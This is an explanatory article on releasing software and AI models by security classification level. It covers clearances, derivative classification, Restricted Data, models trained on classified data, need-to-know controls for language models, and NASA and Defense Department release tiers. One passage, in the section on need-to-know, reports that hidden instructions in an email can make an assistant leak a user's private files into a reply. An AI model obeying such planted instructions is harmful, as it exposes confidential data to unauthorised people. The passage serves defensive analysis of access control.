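# Graduated release of sensitive software and AI models by security classification level

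## Levels, clearances and the decisions involved in giving access

Graduated release means distributing software, technical data or an AI model in steps, so that each group of recipients gets only what its members are allowed to hold. A military laboratory might publish one version of a program, give a fuller one to approved contractors, and keep the complete one on a closed network for a few dozen of its own staff. Governments have long treated documents this way and now do the same with software. During 2026, governments and AI companies applied something similar to the strongest commercial AI models.

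Graduated release depends on a scale of secrecy and rules about who may see what. The United States publishes more of both than most countries do.

### The American levels, and the British ones

The lowest level is information that anyone may have. The next is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which law or policy requires agencies and their contractors to protect. Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* explains that CUI includes material that the government creates or possesses and material that others create or possess on its behalf. People don't need a clearance to see CUI, but they must follow rules for handling it. In its 2026 training text, the Department of Defense (DoD), which the present administration calls the Department of War, tells staff to encrypt CUI in email and on mobile devices, and to process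 it only on equipment that the government has supplied or approved.

Contractors often struggle to tell which of their material counts as CUI. In September 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises both CUI and classification, told agencies to identify CUI for the contractor in every contract that requires access to it. The CUI label does not by itself exempt a record from public-records requests. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a 2026 Pentagon proposal to let the defense secretary withhold CUI.

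The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three classified levels above CUI by the harm that a leak could do. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. Finally, it must fall into one of eight subject areas, which include weapons systems, cryptology and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. A program that a company writes for its own customers therefore starts outside the classification system, however much harm it could do.

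No set number of lives or amount of money separates "serious" damage from "exceptionally grave" damage. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, calls the phrase about damage to national security vague and notes that the CIA sometimes overrules the State Department's approval to declassify a document. Under the order, an official in significant doubt about whether to classify should not, and one in significant doubt between two levels should choose the lower. In practice, officials seem to err towards classifying too much. Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* cites an August 2026 notice in which the Air Force admitted to high error rates and frequent overclassification.

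Presidents have issued several classification orders since 1951, and this one is still in force. ISOO (2026) treated it as binding in a March notice on AI and relied on it in an August notice on appeals (ISOO, 2026). ISOO's list of notices, which extends to 4 November 2026, shows no sign of a successor. A separate order, Executive Order 13556, covers CUI, and ISOO described agencies' duties under it as continuing in a September notice. Congress has little role in any of this. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

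Compartments narrow access within a level. A person with a Top Secret clearance cannot see the information in a compartment until its managers admit them. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect sources and methods, and other departments have special access programs, which work similarly. Unless the president authorises otherwise, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create a special access program. They may do so only if a statute requires it or there is a specific finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary access rules for its level will not protect it. Membership must stay reasonably small, and the agency must review the program every year.

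Britain has three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), Official covers most of what the public sector produces, from text ready for publication to material whose loss could do moderate damage. That is roughly what Americans divide between public information and CUI, and possibly some of what they call Confidential. HM Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* stresses that Official-Sensitive is a marking within Official, not a separate level. The British definitions also cover likely attackers and computer networks. Officials protecting Top Secret material must assume that hostile states will make stealing it a priority and will keep trying for a long time, and Secret information requires secure networks on dedicated physical infrastructure. The American order defines its levels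 by damage alone and leaves networks to separate procedures.

### Clearance and need to know

A clearance is a government decision to trust a person with information up to a given level, so a Top Secret clearance also covers Secret and Confidential information. A clearance alone does not give access, for which the Obama administration set three conditions: a favourable decision on the person's eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. The Justice Department's rule, in eCFR's *Access to classified information*, sets the same three conditions and requires that the need to know be "demonstrated".

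The eligibility decision follows an investigation, in which investigators may look into an applicant's jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and criminal record, and may interview neighbours and relatives. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* relays figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. As of early 2025, the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average, against a goal of 114. A programmer who joins a project might therefore wait almost seven months to see the most sensitive part of the code. Governments sometimes grant interim access during the wait, as President Trump did in January 2025 for incoming officials, for up to six months. In Britain, Official requires only a pre-employment check, regular access to Secret material requires a Security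 Check, and regular access to Top Secret material requires Developed Vetting, a deeper inquiry.

Need to know is a judgement about whether a person's work requires the information. In the United States, whoever lawfully holds the information usually makes that judgement. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines is not entitled to see Confidential papers about tanks. The executive order on classified information lets agencies waive the need to know for historians and former presidents. It also lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without a clearance in an emergency that threatens life. The agency head must disclose as little as possible, and the information stays classified.

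Both countries also worry that people who need information won't get it. Under the American order, agencies must make classified information as accessible as possible to those who meet the three conditions, and British policy pairs the need to know with a "need to share". Anyone deciding who gets a program has to both limit access and share with those who need it, and these aims sometimes conflict.

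### Four decisions that people run together

People who work with classified material describe documents, engineers and servers as "Secret", but the word reflects a different decision by a different official in each case. Whether to hand over a copy is a further decision, which has no such shorthand. In a hypothetical example that illustrates these distinctions, a navy laboratory writes a program that predicts how far away a new radar can detect a ship, and a contractor wants to use it.

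The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates can make original decisions to classify information, as can officials to whom they have delegated that power in writing. Hundreds of people in the Defense Department hold it. One of them decides that the radar's detection range is Secret, and the laboratory's programmers then carry that marking over into the code, following the source document or a classification guide (a list of what is secret in a given field and at what level). The order calls this second kind of decision derivative classification. Harper gives the last government-wide count, for 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 to one. The ratio is rough, because the agencies' data was so poor that ISOO then stopped publishing the totals. Still, the person who marks a piece of software has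 almost never weighed the harm that its loss would do.

An agency head or a delegate decides whether the contractor's engineer is trustworthy enough to be cleared for Secret information, and need not consider the radar when doing so.

The laboratory, or the program office above it, decides whether to release a copy to the contractor, as it does for any other recipient, and chooses the version and conditions. Agencies often sort recipients into release tiers that run from a single project team up to the public. By default, an agency that has received classified information may pass it to another agency or American organisation without asking the originator, as long as the recipients meet the three conditions for access. This does not apply if the originator has marked the information as needing permission first. Sending it to a foreign government requires the originator's consent or some other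 legal authority. Neither release nor a leak lowers the classification level, so a Secret program that appears on a public website is still Secret until an official declassifies it.

The contractor also needs an approved computer to run the program on. An authorising official approves it by signing an authorisation to operate (formerly called accreditation), which accepts the risk of running a particular system with particular data. The Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The security requirements come from elsewhere in government. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the president re-established the Committee on National Security Systems and made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for national security systems.

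A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The engineer may hold a Secret clearance and work on the radar every day, and the laboratory can still refuse to send the code. If it does send it, the engineer may have no authorised machine to run it on. If the contractor's server is authorised for Secret data, that authorisation does not entitle its other cleared users to open the radar program. The Pentagon also separates these matters in its planning. In an October 2026 memorandum, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, it asks an advisory board to study how vendors obtain authorisation, network access and user accounts, and lists the three separately.

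### What a recipient actually receives

"A copy of the program" can mean several things, and they give away very different amounts.

Source code is the text that programmers write. Anyone who knows the language can use it to see how the program works, change the program, or reuse parts of it in other software. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions that do the same job but are very hard for a person to read. The laboratory might therefore send the contractor only the compiled version, so that the contractor can use the radar program without learning its methods. However, a skilled analyst can still recover a good deal of the logic, and a figure such as the radar's range may remain in the file almost unchanged.

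Input data is whatever the program works on, and it has its own level. If an officer types Secret figures into a commercial spreadsheet program, the resulting file is Secret, but anyone can still buy the program.

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Nearly all the value is in the weights. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model, train it further and remove restrictions its developer built in. The developer has no practical way of getting the weights back.

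Hosted access avoids this. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send in requests and receive answers. The provider can refuse some requests, log the rest and close accounts, none of which it can do once a user has a copy of the weights. But the provider also receives everything users type. In its March notice, ISOO forbade federal staff to put classified information or CUI into an AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such material. An agency that wants to use a commercial model on classified information must therefore run it on accredited infrastructure that the agency controls, which gives the developer reason to worry about the security of the weights.

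### Why a program is harder to grade than a document

An agency marks each portion of a document to show whether it is classified and at what level. A reader can then cut out a Secret paragraph and pass on the rest. If the classified part is small, the order directs classifiers to move it into a separate addendum whenever practicable.

A program is harder to separate by level than a report. The navy's radar program might contain a public mathematics library, a display from a commercial product, some maintenance data that counts as CUI, and one short Secret routine that holds the detection range. Programmers can mark those parts in the source code, but the compiler merges them into a single file, which has to carry the level of its most sensitive part. A report is still readable with a paragraph missing, but a program without its Secret routine may not start or, worse, may run and give wrong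 answers.

Documents also change less than software. An official who classifies a document sets a date or event for its declassification, often ten years away and sometimes 25, and can expect the text to be the same then. A software team may release a new version every week, and even a small fix can add a Secret figure. When a contractor without classification authority produces something that seems to need classifying, the order gives the responsible agency 30 days to decide, and a team releasing weekly would put out four more versions in that time.

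A program's output is the hardest part to classify. A supply program might combine unclassified fuel deliveries, leave rosters and harbour bookings to show which ships will sail next week. The order lets officials classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not and that meets the ordinary standards for classification. The Cabinet Office likewise warns that large sets of Official data may need extra controls when someone combines them. With paper records, a person has to combine the items and may notice what they reveal together. The supply program, whose code may contain nothing secret, combines whatever its user requests, with new data each time and no classifier watching.

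AI models make this worse because their output is hard to predict. ISOO distinguishes "open" AI systems, whose answers to similar inputs may change over time, from "closed" ones, which give consistent output for identical inputs, and it lists pre-trained models without updates as closed. This fits language models badly because most of them select each word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer even when the weights haven't changed. An official can vouch for a document after reading all of it, but finding nothing Secret in a thousand of a model's answers doesn't guarantee that the next one will be free of Secret information.

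## Deciding what level a program or an AI model belongs to

A program's level depends on the facts it contains and on what a user can work out by running it. In the United States, an official classifies the facts, an agency lists them in a guide, and programmers apply the guide to the code. A different law covers nuclear weapons information, and neither system fits AI models well.

### From a fact to a marking

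An official with original classification authority decides whether to classify a piece of information, such as a missile's range. Once satisfied that the information meets the conditions on ownership, subject and damage, the official records the level, who made the decision, the responsible office, the date or event for declassification, and a short reason. Under the Obama administration's order, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, to save an agency from embarrassment or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security, which should keep much of the physics in military software unclassified.

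Agencies must then write these decisions into classification guides. A guide divides a subject into elements and gives the level and duration of secrecy for each. For example, it might classify a radar's maximum range as Secret for 25 years but leave the radar's existence unclassified. An official with authority to classify at the highest level in the guide must personally approve it in writing. More than two thousand guides were in use when Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which follows secrecy policy.

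Most people who mark software classify it derivatively, which the order defines as incorporating, paraphrasing, restating or "generating in new form" information that is already classified. They must be identifiable for each decision, list their sources and adopt the longest period of secrecy among them. The highest classification level among the sources also carries over. In an example from ClearanceJobs, a website for people with clearances, a summary of several documents is Top Secret as a whole even though only a few of its sentences come from a Top Secret passage.

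The rule on compilations, under which harmless facts can become Secret when combined, applies only to unclassified items, so it doesn't make a collection of Secret files Top Secret. To classify the collection as Top Secret, an official with authority at that level would presumably have to make a new original classification decision about what it reveals.

### An invented radar simulation

In this invented example, a contractor builds the Air Force a simulation that predicts how far away a hostile radar can detect an American transport aircraft. The calculation engine is open source. One data file describes the aircraft and is CUI, and another holds the hostile radar's parameters, which an intelligence agency has classified Secret.

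The engine uses the standard radar equation, which is in textbooks:

R⁴ = P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ S)

Here R is the detection range. The threat file supplies the radar's power P, its antenna gain G, its wavelength λ and the weakest echo it can detect, S. The aircraft file supplies the radar cross-section σ, which measures how strongly the aircraft reflects radar. The resulting grades are as follows.

| Part | Grade | Reason |
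|---|---|---|
| Engine source code | Unclassified and public | Published physics, with no threat figures |
| Aircraft file | CUI | Military technical data, subject to export control |
| Threat file | Secret | The intelligence agency's guide lists the parameters as Secret |
| Engine with the aircraft file | CUI | Contains nothing classified |
| Assembled program with both files | Secret | Takes the highest level inside it |
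| Output from the real threat file | Secret | Reveals the radar's performance |
| Output from made-up threat figures | CUI | Can reveal the aircraft's cross-section |

Even a single distance in the output can reveal Secret information about the radar, because the engine is public and a reader who also has the aircraft file can run the equation backwards. Suppose the program prints 200 kilometres for an aircraft with a cross-section of 16 square metres. Range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so the same radar would detect one with a cross-section of one square metre at half the distance, or 100 kilometres. The reader can calculate the radar's range against any other aircraft of known cross-section in the same way, even though no line of the threat file appears in the output.

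The engine's classification level depends on how the programmers handle threat data. The engine stays public if it reads the data from the threat file each time it starts. But if someone types a real threat figure into the source code for a quick test and forgets to remove it, that copy of the engine is Secret.

A version with no secrets in it could still be classified because of compilation. Suppose the team replaces the threat file with published figures for American air-defence radars, adds public terrain maps and simulates ten thousand flight paths. The results show one valley through which an aircraft could reach an air base undetected. None of the inputs reveals that gap, so an original classification authority could classify the result. But someone has to notice the gap first, and the contractor's engineers can't decide the level themselves unless a classification guide already covers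 it. A project like this would benefit from having guide entries for its outputs before anyone runs the simulation.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it exists, whereas information under the executive order is open until an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls nuclear weapons information Restricted Data, a category that covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has removed from the category. Congress introduced the category in 1946 to continue the Manhattan Project's wartime controls, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, mostly concerns how forces would use the weapons. Despite its name, it is still classified,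 according to FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*.

Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that information can be Restricted Data no matter who produced it or how. A student who works out a bomb design from library books has produced Restricted Data. By the same reasoning, a programmer whose simulation arrives at a bomb design has too. Passing it on is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

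In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources, but government lawyers argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never gave a final ruling.

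Officials have rarely used the Act against private work. FAS reported only one case, then published a correction. The director of the Energy Department's classification office recalled at least one other, which involved separating isotopes with lasers. A former director remembered the department classifying some of a private company's work on laser fusion in the early 1970s.

### Whether the government can classify a company's model

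Suppose a company uses its own money and data it gathered itself to train a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers. The model's subject matter and the damage it could do would probably meet the executive order's criteria for classification, since the order covers technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. But the order doesn't allow the weights to be classified, because the government neither owns nor controls them and nobody produced them for it.

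If an agency pays a company to build a model, the weights are plausibly information produced for the government, so the agency might be able to classify them. An agency's own findings about a commercial model are also government information, so it could classify its test results while the model remained on sale. Classifying the results would let officials hide what they know about the model's dangers, but it would not stop anyone from using the model.

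Some people therefore look to Restricted Data as a precedent. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research. The analogy has some force because the harm from a leaked weapon design doesn't depend on whether a government or private laboratory produced it, and the same could be true of a model. Weights also can't be recalled once they are public.

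The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to part of what models do. Zhang and Henderson think that a model which produces instructions for a nuclear weapon could well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. In their view, published weights, or some part of them, might also be Restricted Data if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, while perhaps only the answers are when the company keeps the weights and can filter what the model produces. They want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them, particularly smaller developers that lack informal contacts in Washington.

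Extending this treatment to AI in general would be much harder. The First Amendment is the obvious obstacle, because courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids publication in advance. Mark and Scher, who are looking for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic case of prior restraint. They think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still regard restrictions on releasing open models or on hosted access as prior restraint. They also hold that Congress would have to grant the authority, so a president probably could not extend classification this way by rewriting the executive order.

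The analogy also has a practical weakness. Restricted Data covers a narrow subject, and most people never need any. A general-purpose model contains whatever makes it dangerous in the same file as its ability to translate letters and write spreadsheets. If the file were classified, the company's engineers would need clearances to work on their own product, and its customers could use it only under a new exception, if at all. Developers abroad could continue their work as before.

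Secrecy might not work. Morland found his material in public sources, as did John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976. Phillips concluded that the government should guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson similarly suggest that if ordinary people have AI models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to concentrate on the later steps towards a weapon. That argument is quite strong for nuclear weapons, which need rare materials, but much weaker for cyberattacks, which need little beyond a computer.

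The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is another possible route, and it does apply to private property. Defence agencies can inspect patent applications, and if they conclude that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. A new training method could in principle fall under such an order. But the process starts with a patent application, so the Act would miss the most secretive companies, which keep their methods and weights as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

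*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 U.S. House committee report, examined invention secrecy, Restricted Data and public cryptography, which academics and companies develop outside government. Cryptography is probably a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are because, like AI, it consists of privately written mathematics with ordinary commercial uses.

### Models trained on classified data

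The ownership problem mostly disappears when the government supplies the training data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays MIT Technology Review's 2026 report of such a plan. Commercial models already answered questions about classified documents on secret networks, but they were not trained on those documents. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would train in a data centre accredited for classified work, using material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. Officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training is expected to produce more accurate and detailed answers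 about situations that resemble past events the public doesn't know about.

No published official rule seems to set the classification level of a trained model's weights. ISOO's March notice on AI covers what staff may type into a system and advises agencies to involve their classification staff in decisions about it, but it does not assign a level to trained weights. Everforth ECS, a contractor, holds that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". A Canisius University blog goes further and describes a model on a Secret network whose answers turn out to amount to Top Secret information. According to the blog, the model itself would then be Top Secret, and its operators would have to take it offline at once and start cleaning the machine.

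The ordinary rules on derivative classification support the same conclusion. Weights trained on Secret reports arguably contain Secret information in a new form, and nobody can show by inspection that they don't. So it is more cautious to classify the weights at the highest level in the training data, as with the Top Secret summary. That level applies only to the copy in the data centre, not to the company's original model.

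Other parts of the procedure are hard to apply to a model. A derivative classifier must list the sources, which for a model could mean a million reports, and must keep the longest period of secrecy among them. One report with 25 years left would therefore keep the whole model classified for 25 years, unless an official reviewed it sooner. Nobody can mark the classification of each portion of a weights file, because training spreads what the model learns across the file. Compilation is a problem even when an agency trains only on its unclassified records, since the model may connect them in ways no official has considered.

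### Need to know inside one set of weights

A classification level determines which clearance a user needs, but two people with the same clearance may not be entitled to the same facts. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, reports an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares data for AI systems. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret agents about Chinese military technology. If the agency trains one model on everything, that analyst could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond's interest is partly commercial, because his company sells an alternative, but his description of the problem seems right.

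Part of the trouble is that a language model has no built-in way to tell who is asking, as *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) observes. Developers can give it the user's role and train it to refuse based on that role, but the refusal then depends on the model's judgement, which may change with the wording of the question.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) proposes a rule that does not depend on the model at all. A person may use a model trained on sensitive documents only if that person may read every one of those documents. For example, if Alice may read the first and second of three reports, Bob the second and third, and Carol all three, then only Carol may use a model trained on all three reports. All three analysts may use a model trained on the second report alone, but that model will have learned very little.

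In a large organisation with many permissions, nobody might be allowed to use a model trained on everything. Bhatt and colleagues therefore look for a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read everything in the set. Finding the combination with the most person-document pairs is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their shortcut starts from the organisation's existing access lists. For each list, it collects every document that all the people on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read them all. It then picks the largest result. Microsoft sells a product based on this method, which suits companies where a few groups share most of the files. Intelligence agencies divide their files into compartments so that few people can read files from several of them, and the usable groups there would probably be small.

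Bhatt and colleagues also explain why the usual defences are not enough. A filter on the answers can search for names or code words, but it can't determine whether an answer came from a document the user may not see, particularly if the model has paraphrased it. Differential privacy is a training method that protects individual records by limiting how much each one can affect the model. But a secret operation may appear in hundreds of related reports, and protecting all of them together would damage the model too much for it to be useful. These defences make leaks less likely, which may be enough for a business, but an agency protecting its informants' names needs stronger protection.

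Developers can also store the knowledge for each access level separately. *AdapterSwap*, described in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), trains a small add-on set of weights, called an adapter, for each access level and loads the ones the user is entitled to. This is similar to how agencies handle paper files. But developers have to train and maintain every adapter, and according to *Permit* (2026), the overhead of such methods becomes substantial as roles, levels and domains multiply.

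The firms that German describes keep secrets out of the model's weights. Their software searches a library that holds only documents the analyst may see, passes the relevant ones to a commercial model and often deletes the exchange afterwards. The model can't reveal the Chinese reports because it has never had them. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, lets an agency apply need to know to documents, as it always has. The software still has to check permissions correctly. Bhatt and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob. Hidden instructions in Bob's email can make the assistant slip material from Alice's files into the reply, even when people review both messages. They also argue that training embeds specialist knowledge better than retrieval does, so agencies that choose retrieval may give up some quality. For material in compartments, that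 loss seems acceptable.

### Over-classification and the October 2026 pilot

All of this assumes the original levels are right. If an official marks one harmless figure Secret, every program that includes it becomes Secret, and perhaps every model trained on it does too. Over-classification may therefore do more damage in software than in paper documents, where a clerk can black out the classified line.

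No reliable figure exists for how common over-classification is, but agencies make so many classification decisions that even a low error rate would matter. If one in a hundred of the 49 million derivative decisions reported for 2017 was wrong, agencies made 490,000 mistakes that year. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, but the Air Force was still admitting to frequent over-classification in 2026. Under Executive Order 13526, people with access are expected to challenge levels they think are wrong, and they can appeal to a panel of several agencies. Harper, of the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes adding rewards for successful challengers and financial penalties for the senior leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify.

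In a memorandum of 5 October 2026, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. Executive Gov reports that the Air Force secretary must begin a limited deployment within 180 days, by early April 2027, and that the under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee it. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) cites an Air Force notice that puts the department's backlog at about 140 million paper pages.

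If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. That could mean a searchable record of officials' decisions, which would help the hundreds of officials who work with outdated programs, or it could mean software that makes the decisions. The executive order requires an identifiable person behind every marking, so ACME can lawfully recommend a level, but a person would have to adopt it. Someone who approves thousands of recommendations a day may not review them carefully.

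Air Force-sponsored research gives some idea of the error rate. Gelbard and Hamilton (2025), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, trained language models to grade declassified government documents. The best model correctly identified a little over 70% of the Top Secret documents, so it might have put nearly 300 out of a thousand Top Secret documents at too low a level. Its overall score, which averages performance across the levels, was 0.75 out of 1. Gelbard and Hamilton had limited training data and used far smaller models than those available in late 2026, so ACME may do much better. They also warn that the human labels are uncertain. This could be the more lasting problem, because software trained on over-classified documents will probably learn to over-classify.

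Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both overclassification and underclassification, and that most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he worried that the software might also make mistakes faster, and that information might reach allies with weaker security before anyone caught the error. Faster declassification also gives an adversary more information to combine. An automated grader or a clerk who judges documents one at a time would miss that risk.

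## Deciding who may receive the code

A classification level rules some recipients out, but within that limit an agency still has to choose a release tier. NASA offers the public its unclassified Flight Optimization System, which engineers use for early aircraft design. It releases FUN3D, an unclassified program that calculates how air flows around an aircraft, only to US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents, some refugees and American organisations.

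### NASA's release types

NASA's current release rules, NPR 2210.1E, took effect in June 2023. According to GlobalSpec's *Release of NASA Software* (2023), the rules cover software that NASA employees write, software that others have given or licensed to the government with a right to release it further, and most other software that NASA lawfully holds. They don't cover classified software, so all the tiers in the table are for unclassified code.

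NASA's 2023–24 catalogue (NASA, 2023) sorts more than 1,000 programs into all of these tiers except the limited US release. That tier comes from the form that NASA developers use to request a release.

| Release type | Who may have the code | What they accept | What they may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | NASA staff and contractors | An acknowledgement, plus a contract clause for contractors | Government work only |
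| Project | Holders of a particular contract, grant or agreement | A usage agreement | Government work under that contract, grant or agreement |
| Interagency | US government agencies | A usage agreement | Government work only |
| Limited US | A partner in a funded Space Act Agreement (NASA's own kind of partnership contract) | A usage agreement | Work with no government purpose, on the agreed terms |
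| US only | US persons | A usage agreement | Use it, but pass it on only with NASA's written approval |
| US and foreign | US persons and, in special circumstances, people abroad | A usage agreement | Use it on the agreed terms |
| General public | Anyone | Usually a usage agreement | Use it with no nondisclosure or export restrictions |
| Open source | Anyone | An open-source licence | Use, change and redistribute it, including the source code |

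A usage agreement is a legal document that sets the terms of release, and the recipient signs it or accepts it by clicking. NASA (2023) also defines a release record, which holds the recipient's name and contact details, the version and the date. Agency policy forbids staff to send software to anyone outside NASA, its contractors and its grantees without an appropriate agreement or record. Some software is available without a usage agreement, such as a space station app that NASA lists as a general public release and that people can download from an app store.

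Under NASA's *SWE-214*, a guide for its software engineers, one civil servant at the agency can give a program to another once the recipient has completed an acknowledgement. For contractors, the guide applies the need-to-know principle to unclassified code, with a contract taking the place of a clearance. A civil servant must request the software for the contractor and confirm that the contractor needs it for government work, that the contract has a clause on government-furnished software, and that the contractor is not a foreign person. The software then goes to that civil servant, who passes it to the contractor.

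Outsiders apply through the online catalogue, and the request goes to an official at the NASA centre that owns the program. In a March notice in the Federal Register (2026), NASA estimated that it would receive 7,000 requests a year, each taking an hour to complete. Applicants must give at least their intended use, citizenship, country of residence, address and phone number.

The same program can appear in two tiers. The catalogue lists ANOPP2, which predicts aircraft noise, as a US and foreign release. A separate entry, for US persons only, bundles it with the older ANOPP, whose measurements ANOPP2 still relies on for conventional aircraft. NASA gives no reason, but the older program or its data is probably more sensitive. If so, a foreign engineer can have the newer program but may not get the part that makes it accurate for conventional aircraft.

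It's less obvious which of the two widest tiers is wider. Marshall's *FAQ*, an older guide for NASA developers, ranks general public release as less restrictive than open source, but the current request form describes open source as having no release restrictions. A general public release may contain only an executable (the compiled program), whereas CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity, counts software as open source only if the public can get the source code and use, study, change and redistribute it. Open-source users still have obligations. NASA has released most of its open-source code under its own licence, the NASA Open Source Agreement. NASA drafted the licence so that anyone who uses or redistributes the code accepts its terms, and the government keeps rights against later recipients.

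Contractors who write code for NASA can't choose the tier themselves. *Contractor's release, publication, and use of data*, part of NASA's procurement rules, requires a contractor to get the contracting officer's written permission before publishing new software or claiming copyright in it. The officer may agree if, for example, the contractor plans to add the code to an open-source project. The contract must then let the government take over distribution if the contractor abandons the code. Contractors may share the code with another federal agency for government purposes without this permission if they respect any markings on it.

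### The Defense Department's distribution statements

The Defense Department marks its technical information, including software, with a distribution statement, lettered A to F, that specifies who may receive the item without further approval. DTIC's *DoDI 5230.24 Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), a guide from the department's technical library, lists 14 reasons for restricting an item and the statements each reason supports.

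| Statement | Who may receive it | Reasons that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | Approval for public release |
| B | US government agencies | Any of the 14 except direct military support |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors | Seven, including export control, critical technology and vulnerabilities |
| D | The Defense Department and its contractors | The same seven as for C |
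| E | The Defense Department only | Any of the 14 |
| F | Only those whom the controlling office or a higher defence authority approves | None from the list |

The statement letters don't consistently run from widest to narrowest release. Statement C allows release to more people than B because it adds contractors, and a civilian agency can receive an item marked B but not one marked D. Someone who assumes B is the next widest tier after A will mistakenly exclude every contractor.

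The seven reasons that allow release to contractors are controlled technical information, critical technology, export control, foreign government information, international agreements, software documentation and vulnerability information. Six others support only B or E, which keep the item inside government: contractor performance evaluations, operations security, patents and inventions, proprietary business information, small-business research, and test and evaluation. Most of these involve commercial interests. For instance, a company could use a rival's test results to win the next contract. Direct military support justifies only E.

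A full Statement B, C, D or E gives the audience, the reason, the date of the decision and the office that made it. For the radar simulation in the previous section, the version with the aircraft file might carry Statement D, with export control as the reason and the Air Force program office as the contact for other requests. Statement F gives no reason, so it is convenient for very sensitive material but harder for anyone else to question.

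The Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), the instruction behind DTIC's guide, requires a distribution statement on new technical information, whether classified or unclassified, so a Secret report has both a classification level and a statement. Officials must also put a temporary notice or statement on drafts. A statement remains in force until the controlling office changes it, and a contractor may not pass on a restricted item without that office's permission.

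The instruction also bars officials from using these markings to keep information from Congress or from another agency that needs it for official work. A marking alone doesn't authorize them to withhold unclassified facts about a weapon's cost or reliability. The department's stated policy is to share technical information as widely as the security, procurement and export rules allow.

According to the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements* page, a distribution statement on a document doesn't automatically make it CUI. Only two CUI categories, export-controlled information and controlled technical information, require a distribution statement in place of the usual CUI marking that limits who may receive a document. A separate "REL TO" notice names the foreign countries or international organisations to which the department has already decided it can release the item.

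### Source code for some and executables for others

NASA's request form separates the choice of source code, an executable or both from the release type. For sensitive programs, this choice can matter as much as the release type, because most users only need to run the program.

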